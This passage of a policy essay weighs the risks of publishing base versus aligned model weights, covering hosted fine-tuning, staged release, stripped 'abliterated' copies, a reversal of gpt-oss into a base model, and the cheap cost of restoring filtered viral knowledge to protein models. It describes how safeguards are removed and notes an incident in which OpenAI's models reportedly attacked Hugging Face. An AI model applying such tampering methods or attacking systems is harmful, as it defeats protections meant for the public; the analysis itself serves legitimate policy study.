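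For eleven months, roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted only by their employers, used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so the usual reviews couldn't detect misuse. A later search of the surviving transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

Giving vetted researchers the weights is riskier, because a developer can't revoke access to a file someone has already downloaded. In early 2023, Meta supplied the base models of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. RAND counted one or possibly two leading models that had leaked irretrievably by 2024, citing this leak and a later one from the French developer Mistral.

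Hosted fine-tuning gives researchers and companies more freedom without giving them the file. The customer sends training data, and the developer trains a private copy of the model and runs it for them. A developer could even offer a base model this way, letting a researcher build an assistant from it while the developer inspects the data and checks the results. The developer can also use defences that a thief would leave out, such as the added safety examples and fixed prompt that the self-checking model in the previous section depended on.

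But inspection can fail. In 2023, researchers broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem. In February 2026, Haiku 4.5 was the most capable Claude model with fine-tuned versions in ordinary use, and Anthropic considered it too weak to need the company's stronger protections. Anthropic's best models were apparently not available in fine-tuned form.

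Customers can also copy abilities without copying weights, by training another model on the answers they receive. Anthropic counts such an attempt as successful if it gathers about 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the other model at risky tasks such as hacking. One of its defences is to give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

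### Widening access in steps

Staged release starts with narrow access and widens it as the developer learns how people use the model. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a base model. It published the smallest version (124 million parameters) in February and the largest (1.5 billion) in November, and studied possible misuse in between.

Today the stages of a release usually differ in kind of access rather than model size. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, proposes monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders as possible steps before releasing weights. At each point the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Defenders with early access could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers had the same model.

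Casper and colleagues note that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning before it publishes the weights may not want to block harmful training data, because it needs to know what people will do once it has no control. If it doesn't block this data, customers have no reason to disguise it, and the developer gets a more realistic picture of how people will use the model while it can still withdraw the service.

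Only the last step, releasing the weights, is irreversible. When testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It couldn't have recalled the copies people had downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Staged release can't fully guard against a patient attacker, who can behave well until the weights come out. The developer also has to stage the base model itself, because months of monitoring an aligned assistant would provide little evidence about what people could do with its base. And if each new model is only slightly better than the last, a slow release may add little to careful testing beforehand.

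### Splitting, locking and encrypting

Some technical proposals would let people run part or all of a model themselves without having a usable copy of it. Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps towards an open release.

In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the others. For each token, the two machines exchange the lists of numbers that pass between layers. The user can't run the model alone, so the developer can end access by refusing to run its layers. But the exchange slows every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Nobody knows how much more effort reconstruction takes as the developer hides more layers, or whether it would be difficult for a large model. Most research on splitting has tried to protect the user's data, not the developer's layers. A developer could hide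 most of the model to be safe, but then the user would have little more than ordinary online access.

Hardware locking, which has precedents in ordinary software, ties a model to particular machines that certify they may run it. It requires specialised secure hardware, which poorer laboratories may be unable to afford, and Casper and colleagues expect it to suit niche uses at best. Users also have physical access to the machine and can attack it. If one person extracts the unlocked weights, the lock no longer protects any copy.

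Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model that only the developer can encrypt inputs for. Users would run the model on their own machines, but they would first have to send each request to the developer, who could refuse it. This would come closest to publishing a base model while keeping control over its use. For now, practical systems handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Even the smallest GPT-2 is too big, and the smallest Llama 2 is more than 70 times too big.

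### If one copy gets out

Critics object that control fails if even one theft succeeds. If attackers make 50 independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. And RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

Supporters can reply that secrecy doesn't have to be permanent to be useful, because a delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. However, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, matching a secret model two years later would take an eighth of the computing, so others would soon have something similar. Methods for building models also leak more easily than weights do, through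 conversations and documents, so a rival may catch up even if the checkpoint stays secret.

The reply is weaker against a state that steals the model in its first month and keeps quiet about it, because the developer would still believe it had control. Filtering the base model's training data would make the stolen copy less useful for misuse, so developers who rely on secrecy still have a reason to filter.

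### Who does the controlling

Controlling access also gives a few companies power over everyone else. Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI could be concentrated in a few laboratories. Solaiman and colleagues mention that companies can monitor sensitive requests and change models without notice. Hosted fine-tuning partly addresses this by letting customers adapt a model to their own purposes, but the company still decides who qualifies and can read what they send. Guarding weights also doesn't restrain a developer's own government. RAND cautions that companies will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

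Researchers object more specifically that some work requires the base model itself. Du and colleagues could compare how base and post-trained models store facts only because they had both sets of weights. A developer could run such experiments on its own servers for approved outsiders, but it would then be choosing who examines its own model.

Researchers without access can also work on smaller or older base models that are already public, as nearly all experiments on tampering and filtering have used. These are enough for developing methods, but not for establishing whether the methods work on the most capable models. This policy denies those models' weights to the outside researchers best placed to check.

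## The case for publishing base weights

Many people who publish base models see retraining as the purpose of the release, whereas the previous sections treat it as a weakness to fix or a reason to keep the weights private. They see a base model as a general tool and hold whoever builds a product from it responsible for that product's safeguards. They expect society to guard against harm at the point where people attempt it, for instance by filtering scam emails or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They can accept the evidence that safeguards in the weights are easy to remove, because they never relied on those safeguards.

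### What Meta was trying to do

With Llama 2, Meta may have wanted to offer a chat model that ordinary people could use safely as it came, and a base model that developers could turn into whatever they needed. Critics often object that Meta worked hard to make the chat model refuse harmful requests, yet published weights that anyone could cheaply retrain. This objection assumes that Meta wanted the refusals to survive retraining.

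Much of the evidence fits this reading, on which the critics fault Meta for missing a goal it didn't have. Touvron and colleagues deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data (about 0.2 per cent of documents, by their classifier's estimate), partly because heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. They also supplied a guide and sample code for adding safety checks to a product's inputs and outputs. They didn't report any test of whether fine-tuning could remove the chat model's refusals, which is odd if the refusals were supposed to withstand it.

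Some of Meta's other decisions fit less well, such as withholding the 34-billion-parameter base model along with the chat version. The paper also mentions bioterrorism and cybercrime as possible misuses and describes efforts to steer the models away from them, so Meta cared about misuse, at least by people who used the chat model unchanged. A deliberate release can still be wrong, and whether publishing a base model without safeguards is justified depends on whether people gain enough from it.

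### What people do with base models

One use is adapting a model to a language its developer neglected. Nearly 90 per cent of Llama 2's pretraining text was English. German, the next most common language Meta identified, made up 0.17 per cent, and Thai fell below the 0.005 per cent needed to appear in Meta's list. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that adapted an open model to Thai.

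An aligned model is a less convenient starting point for this kind of work. Teaching a model a new language takes a lot of text, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken safeguards. Someone who retrains an aligned model heavily will probably have to repeat much of its post-training, so they lose little by starting from the base model. For a small change, such as teaching an assistant a company's product names, the aligned model is usually the better choice.

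A base model also lets people avoid the developer's decisions about what a model should refuse. Touvron and colleagues say that Llama 2-Chat is sometimes overly cautious. A team building a hate-speech detector needs a model that can handle hateful text, and may not want to undo someone else's training first. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who used models without safety filters because they were simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech. Those researchers needed an unfiltered model but not necessarily its weights, since a developer could host a base model for approved researchers.

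Other research does need the weights. For example, Du and colleagues compare base models with post-trained ones, and *TamperBench* tests whether base models are easier to turn to harmful use. Studying how abilities develop during pretraining requires intermediate checkpoints. Kapoor and colleagues point out that few developers publish these, and that tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data too.

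Published weights also let outsiders test safety claims. Because the models were public, Qi and colleagues could expose weaknesses in TAR, and Li and colleagues could do the same for Maini's safety-pretrained model. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who use open models, points out that researchers with the weights can mount stronger attacks and examine more thoroughly how a model works. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies can withdraw hosted models or change them without notice.

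Publishing weights makes this scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an index in which developers of open-weight models were more transparent on average, especially about how they built their models. This is only a correlation, and companies that value openness may simply publish both weights and documentation.

### Who decides what a model may do

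Kapoor and colleagues also make a political argument. People increasingly get information and communicate through AI models, and a company that keeps its weights private decides alone what its models will and won't do. With open weights, other developers can choose differently. This argument applies especially to base models, because the developer makes many of those choices in post-training.

They add that relying on one model for many products is risky, because those products may all fail in the same way. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that affected a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors. People can customise open models more freely, so products built on them may vary more.

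But a popular base model can create the same problem. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications built on a few open base models will share any flaws in them, and that the developer can't make anyone install a correction. Customisation helps only if it changes the faulty part. Since post-training leaves most of a base model's knowledge in place, assistants built from the same base could sound quite different and still make the same mistake.

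### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations made a version of this case to the US government in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) described them as a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. The others included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. By 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and EleutherAI. Anthropic was not on the list and published its own position three days after the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open-weight models.

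The signatories argue that open weights let universities, public bodies and small firms build on advanced models without paying to train one. They say customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They ask policymakers to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a legitimate way to improve models.

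On safety, the signatories acknowledge that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They point to open-source software, whose code many people can inspect and repair.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had already questioned the comparison with software. Finding a flaw in a model takes a lot of time and resources, and the fix is often complicated and hard to apply. Attackers also have no reason to install an update that makes a model safer.

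The letter never mentions base models. Most of the benefits it lists, such as lower costs, control of data and freedom from a single supplier, would also come from publishing only the aligned model. A government could accept nearly all of the letter and still ask developers to withhold the base model. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that run open models. That commercial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but it does make their support weak evidence for it. The academic case is more useful on base models because it identifies research that depends on them.

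### Defences outside the model

If a published base model has no safeguards, protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most protection should come from there anyway, because a model lacks information about how people will use its output. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link, may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work better, and they work regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the message.

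They make a similar argument about biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask about general laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse many legitimate biology questions to be sure of not helping that person. They allow a few exceptions, mainly sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

The cost formula used earlier can show why this approach is attractive. It gives the price of obtaining a dangerous ability, but an attacker must also get past society's defences to use it. If D is the cost of doing so, the total is

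**min(R + min(S, B), O) + D**

In the earlier example, withholding the base model gained nothing because another model offered the same ability for 300 dollars. A defence that adds 5,000 dollars to D would still raise the attacker's total cost to 5,300 dollars, because the attacker has to get past it whichever model they use.

However, D may fall as models improve. A model that can only write a phishing email leaves the attacker to do everything else. One that can also find victims, take over accounts and hide its activity lowers D as well, and defences that were adequate against the first model may not stop it.

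The argument about context also applies better to refusals than to knowledge, because filtering the pretraining data can work without any information about users' intentions. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more broadly that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Publishing base weights is compatible with this view, since a developer can filter the data first.

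Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that because anyone can now generate a realistic video, everyone has to learn new ways to judge whether a video is genuine, while the developers keep the profits. They also acknowledge that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and spot misuse that no single request would reveal. A developer gives up that ability when it publishes the weights.

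In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the same two authors argue that restricting models gains at most a few months, because open models are only that far behind the best closed ones. They would rather governments pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of DNA orders. But they concede that governments have done little of this so far, which weakens the case for publishing the most capable base models now, since these defences are supposed to make publication safe.

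### A release nobody can undo

A company can correct most mistakes with a hosted model, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company has no such control over a downloaded copy. Seger and colleagues argue that the danger grows as models become more capable, and that developers should not release some future models openly, at least at first.

A base model can also become more dangerous after release, even though the file doesn't change, because post-training methods improve and people can connect the model to new tools. A developer's test of the worst anyone can do with a base model in 2026 doesn't cover what somebody will be able to do with it in 2028. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time a base model has caused such harm, thousands of people may have copies.

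Supporters of publication reply that defenders get the same tools as attackers. For example, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company.

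The incident is a good example of why defenders want weights, and it also shows that an attack can come from an unpublished model. But it gives less support for publishing base models. GLM-5.2 was apparently a finished assistant, since the staff put it to work at once. Hugging Face says the incident is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Companies could give vetted security teams a hosted version with fewer restrictions, but the teams would then have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company during an emergency.

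The reply is also more convincing for software than for biology. A defender who finds a weakness in a program before an attacker does can often fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding these weaknesses have been freely available for years and came to be used mainly for defense. They also admit that the early years of internet attacks were painful and that AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Nobody can fix human bodies in the same way. Screening DNA orders and controlling dangerous materials would help, but neither depends on the public having a base model that knows how to make a pathogen.

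The strength of the case for publication therefore depends on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Much of the research described above used such models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases more generally, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, though changing course would affect only future releases.

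## Does keeping the base back help once the aligned model is public?

A developer who accepts part of the case for open weights may compromise by publishing the aligned model and keeping the base model private. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have released models this way since August 2025.

Whether this reduces misuse depends on min(S, B), the cheaper of stripping the aligned model (S) and restarting from the base (B). Without the base, the attacker has to pay S. Leaving aside missing knowledge and outside alternatives, withholding the base therefore raises the attacker's cost by

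**S − min(S, B) = max(0, S − B)**

If stripping costs 500 dollars and restarting costs 50, withholding the base adds 450 dollars. With those prices reversed, it adds nothing.

Restarting costs an attacker more as the task gets harder, but stripping out the safety training costs about the same for any task. This is because the developer has already trained the abilities into the aligned model. Withholding the base model is therefore least likely to help against the misuse that requires the most ability.

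### Which developers publish the base

Developers differ, and at least one has changed its practice.

| Model | Developer | Released | Base version published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 2025 | Not by the time of Moonshot AI's 2025 comparison |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss (two sizes) | OpenAI | August 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 (two sizes) | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Yes |
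| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | No |

The collection page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) includes a base version, but the model card for the company's *Kimi K3* covers only a post-trained model that always reasons before it answers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists four versions of Inkling and its smaller sibling, none of them a base model. Thinking Machines Lab calls Inkling a good "base for customization", meaning that the post-trained model is a good starting point for fine-tuning. Soon after the release, a user asked on the Hugging Face page for Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* whether the company would publish the base weights.

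Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines don't explain in their model cards why they left out the base. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, but that warning is about the post-trained models, which OpenAI published anyway. These releases therefore aren't evidence that developers consider the base more dangerous. A company might also withhold a base model so that rivals can't build competing assistants from it, or because few customers want it.

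Demand for base models is low. In May 2026, DeepSeek's page showed about 11,400 downloads of the larger V4 base model and 2.97 million of its post-trained version, roughly 260 times as many. In late 2025, Kimi K2's base model had 4,700 downloads, and its three post-trained versions had about 337,000 combined. These counts include repeated and automated downloads, so they don't measure the number of users.

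Withholding the base would thus inconvenience relatively few people, but they include researchers who can't do their work without it. For example, when Moonshot AI published comparisons for its *Kimi K2 Base*, it used an older Qwen model because Alibaba hadn't released the base of the newer one. Low demand doesn't make a published base safe, because one person who retrains it can post the result for everyone else.

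### What someone who restarts has to supply

DeepSeek's published scores for the base and post-trained versions of V4-Pro, its larger model, give some idea of what post-training adds. The post-trained version can answer directly or reason at length first.

| Test | Base (%) | Post-trained, answering directly (%) | Post-trained, maximum reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 55.2 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
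| Broad exam (MMLU-Pro) | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| Contest mathematics (HMMT, February 2026) | not reported | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | not reported | 73.6 | 80.6 |

The base model recalls facts almost as well as the finished model at its best. The test conditions differ, since DeepSeek gave the base model several solved examples before each question, but the result fits the earlier evidence that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. An attacker who mostly needs facts would lose little by starting from the base model.

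The mathematics scores suggest a much larger loss on tasks that require long reasoning. The scores come from two settings of one post-trained model, so they don't directly measure what post-training added. But models learn to reason at length largely in post-training, which is also when OpenAI taught gpt-oss to browse the web and run code. Someone who restarted from V4-Pro's base and trained it only on ordinary conversations would probably get an assistant without most of the ability to reason at length.

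This training can take a lot of computing. Thinking Machines began Inkling's post-training with supervised fine-tuning on answers generated by other open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. This stage took a small fraction of the computing used in post-training, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* gives the model's score on a set of reasoning tests as 0.264 after the supervised stage and 0.356 on release. The supervised stage therefore brought the model to about three-quarters of its final score.

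Developers also keep improving models after release. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model, describes an October 2026 update that changed only the weights, less than six weeks after the original release. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on a test of command-line work rose from 31.2 to 42.3. The guide doesn't describe the training behind the update, but it was probably further post-training. An attacker can download each new version and remove its safety training, while an attacker who started from an older base model would have to make comparable improvements alone.

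Some evidence suggests that a restart can nevertheless produce a capable model with little training. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter base model that its developers fine-tuned on 6.33 billion tokens, without reinforcement learning. They compared the result with fully post-trained models of similar size on programming and cybersecurity tasks, and concluded that it was already strong as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools. They present the comparison as a guide to how much additional post-training could improve the model, not as a like-for-like test. The training was light for a developer, but it used about 20 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models.

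Publishing the aligned model also makes it easier to start again from the base model. Through distillation, an attacker can train the base model on the aligned model's answers to harmless programming and reasoning tasks, which the aligned model should not refuse. Thinking Machines did much the same with other companies' models. Tools are also becoming easier to get. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI published software for running AI agents at scale along with the model. Inkling can do some of the fine-tuning work itself. In a demonstration, it wrote and ran a job to train itself to avoid the letter "e", which took about 27 minutes.

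These developments lower B, but many of them lower S too, because someone stripping an aligned model can use the same tools. An attacker who copies the aligned model's abilities into a base model has to recreate what stripping would have preserved, which makes sense only if the safeguards are unusually hard to remove.

### What stripping keeps

People already remove safeguards from many aligned models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. "Abliterated" refers to a way of removing refusals from a model's internal activity, and Heretic is a tool for removing them. Uploaders chose the labels, so the figure doesn't show how many of the models work well or are near-copies of one another. "Uncensored" could also describe an assistant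 trained from a base model to answer without refusing. The figure is therefore good evidence that models without safeguards are easy to find, but it is not an exact count of aligned models that had their safeguards removed.

Stokel-Walker found copies of some of the most capable open-weight models with their restrictions removed, including GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The uploader of one GLM-5.3 copy reported that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that, with its restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12 per cent of attempts.

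Those results come close to showing that stripping gives an attacker a capable and compliant model, but they measure compliance and hacking ability separately, so a stripped model could comply with every request and still do the work less well. *TamperBench* partly addressed this by counting an attack only if the model's general knowledge score fell by no more than a tenth, and all 21 of its models still became highly compliant. But a test of general knowledge wouldn't necessarily detect a loss of skill at long programming tasks, the ability an attacker would most want to keep.

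People who can't remove a model's safeguards themselves only need to download one of these copies and run it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing such models to everyone goes much further. In October, Hugging Face removed one GLM-5.3 copy marketed for cyberattacks. If platforms removed such copies consistently, S would rise for casual users. A public base model would still be little use to most of them because they can't retrain it.

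### An imitation of a withheld base

Researchers can also make an aligned model behave like a base model again. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller model that continues ordinary text instead of acting as an assistant. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the training took four days on eight high-end processors, or 768 processor-hours. OpenAI's figures imply that training the original model took somewhat more than 210,000 hours on slightly older processors, so the reversal needed less than 0.4 per cent as much processor time.

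Morris said he had recovered the "distribution" of OpenAI's original base model, meaning the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, "with some error". He did not recover the original model itself, but two models with different weights can produce similar text. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error directly, because the company hasn't published the original.

Morris's version also retains traces of the post-training. It answers some requests that gpt-oss refuses, including requests for help with weapons, but it sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot if a prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. It can still solve reasoning problems in gpt-oss's usual format, although less well than before.

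Morris's model is a useful substitute for the base model if you want freer writing or want to study what the model has memorised. In short tests, it reproduced passages from three of six books. It's poorly suited to research on what post-training changes, because Morris made it from the post-trained model and can't have removed every effect of that training.

For an attacker, the imitation is mainly another stripped model. Its cost belongs in S because it is made from the aligned weights. It is less attractive than a copy that has lost only its refusals, because it has also lost reasoning ability. But it shows that once the aligned model is public, withholding the base model doesn't keep its knowledge or way of writing out of reach.

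### When withholding would help

On this evidence, keeping the base back adds little protection for most open-weight models today. Stripping the safety training from the aligned model takes little work and preserves much of the other training that an attacker starting from the base would have to replace. When starting from the base also takes little work, as it does for simple text or stored facts, having the base saves the attacker very little.

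Withholding the base model would matter more if the aligned model's safeguards were much harder to remove, but independent tests of hardened models don't yet show that safeguards can be made that durable. Withholding would also help if the developer had removed dangerous knowledge from only the aligned model, because the base model would still contain it. However, current unlearning methods are so easy to undo that this benefit is also small.

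A developer might still withhold the base model as a precaution, since publication is irreversible. This is reasonable while the developer is deciding how to release the model. It is less convincing once an aligned model with weak safeguards is public, because later hardening won't change the copies people already have, so the model has to be hardened before its first public release.

A direct comparison could settle how much withholding the base model helps. Researchers would choose a model whose base and aligned versions are both available, such as DeepSeek V4, and set a target for both compliance and ability. For example, the modified model might have to answer 90 per cent of a set of prohibited but harmless test requests and repair 70 per cent of the faults in a software test. One team would strip the aligned model and another would start from the base, with access to the same tools and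 to the aligned model's answers. Each would record the computing, data and skilled labour it needed. Repeating this at several levels of ability would show at which levels, if any, starting from the base takes fewer resources than stripping the aligned model (B is lower than S).

*TamperBench* attacked both kinds of model but didn't compare what it cost to bring each to the same level of skill. A developer that hasn't released its base could run the full comparison privately. Thinking Machines Lab has already done roughly half of this. Before releasing Inkling, it tested versions with their refusals suppressed (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). To complete the comparison, it would also need to train an assistant that doesn't refuse from Inkling's base, and record what each version cost to make.

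## How much does it cost to restore what was removed?

An attacker who wants knowledge that the developer kept out of pretraining has to pay to restore it, whichever model they start from. This cost, R, includes compute, suitable training data, and skilled work. The compute costs less than 100 dollars in the experiments below, but researchers know far less about the cost of the data and the work.

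### From tokens to dollars

Papers report attacks in training steps, in tokens, or as multiples of some other method, which makes them hard to compare. A common rule of thumb converts them to one scale:

**computing = 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. An H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, but training programs reach only part of that. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume 34 per cent of the maximum and a rental price of 4 dollars an hour. At those rates, 10¹⁸ operations cost about 3.30 dollars.

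An attacker needed to train on 2.09 million tokens to restore the ability to predict medical papers in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi had trained away from medicine. The model has 1.03 billion parameters, so this training requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take 38 seconds on one H100 and cost about 4 cents. For a model of the same size protected only by filtering, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens, or about two seconds of training.

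Suppression therefore made the attack 20 times as expensive, which added about 4 cents to the bill. The multiple is useful for comparing two defences, but whether an attacker can afford the attack depends on the total. At this model size, the attack would have to use more than 200,000 times as many tokens for computing alone to cost 10,000 dollars.

The 4-cent attack doesn't restore everything, however. A model can match the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers and still be worse at answering medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how far their 521-million-parameter models fell short of the unfiltered model at producing correct exam answers. The filtered model's gap was 1.37 before the attack and 1.54 when it caught up on medical papers, so the attack hadn't improved its exam answers. The suppressed model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32. Both models also lost some ability in biology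 and general subjects during the attack.

Even the longest attack on the largest model comes to only five minutes of computing and 33 cents. That attack left the model worse at medical questions than the filtered one. An attacker could afford to continue for much longer, but nobody has tested how much more ability that would restore.

### Restoring viruses to protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured how hard it is to restore what was removed from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. Some leave viral proteins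 out of the training data because the models could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The team trained models from scratch with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The unfiltered collection held 49.5 million proteins, and the team made four filtered versions of it, each removing only some of the proteins that the previous version removed.

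| Tier | What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77 |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms | 130,503 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11 |

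At the largest size, the team could afford only the unfiltered model and the two broadest filters.

Filtering had little effect on the small models and more on the large ones. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when both rank the mutations in the same order. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 with the tier 1 filter. The filter therefore removed almost two-thirds of the improvement from using a larger model. For other proteins, the correlation rose by almost exactly the same amount with and without the filter.

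The damage was uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the extra prediction errors in the largest tier 1 model. For the family that includes influenza, the mutation score fell by only 0.018, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from the filter on that test, even though the average suggests it worked.

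The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They tested the models only at intervals, so they could only narrow the training needed for recovery to a range. The table covers the broadest filter, and the recovery figures are for proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, on which the models recovered slowly.

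| Parameters | Extra error on viral proteins before fine-tuning | Tokens to recover (billions) | Computing (10¹⁸ operations) | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | under 0.14 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | under 0.14 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.29–0.44 | 1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 0.92–1.05 | 4.1–4.6 | 14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.79–1.31 | 14–24 | 47–79 |

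Restoring the largest model's average mutation score cost even less, about 16 to 23 dollars. The recovery also persisted after the models were fine-tuned on laboratory measurements. The recovered model and the never-filtered one scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins, while a model that was still filtered scored 0.063 lower. Recovery made predictions for other proteins slightly worse, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral proteins.

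Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, for 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so a fully trained model might take more effort to restore. But they tried only one kind of attack, and another may take less effort. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, which is only an indirect measure of its ability to cause harm.

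### The published attacks side by side

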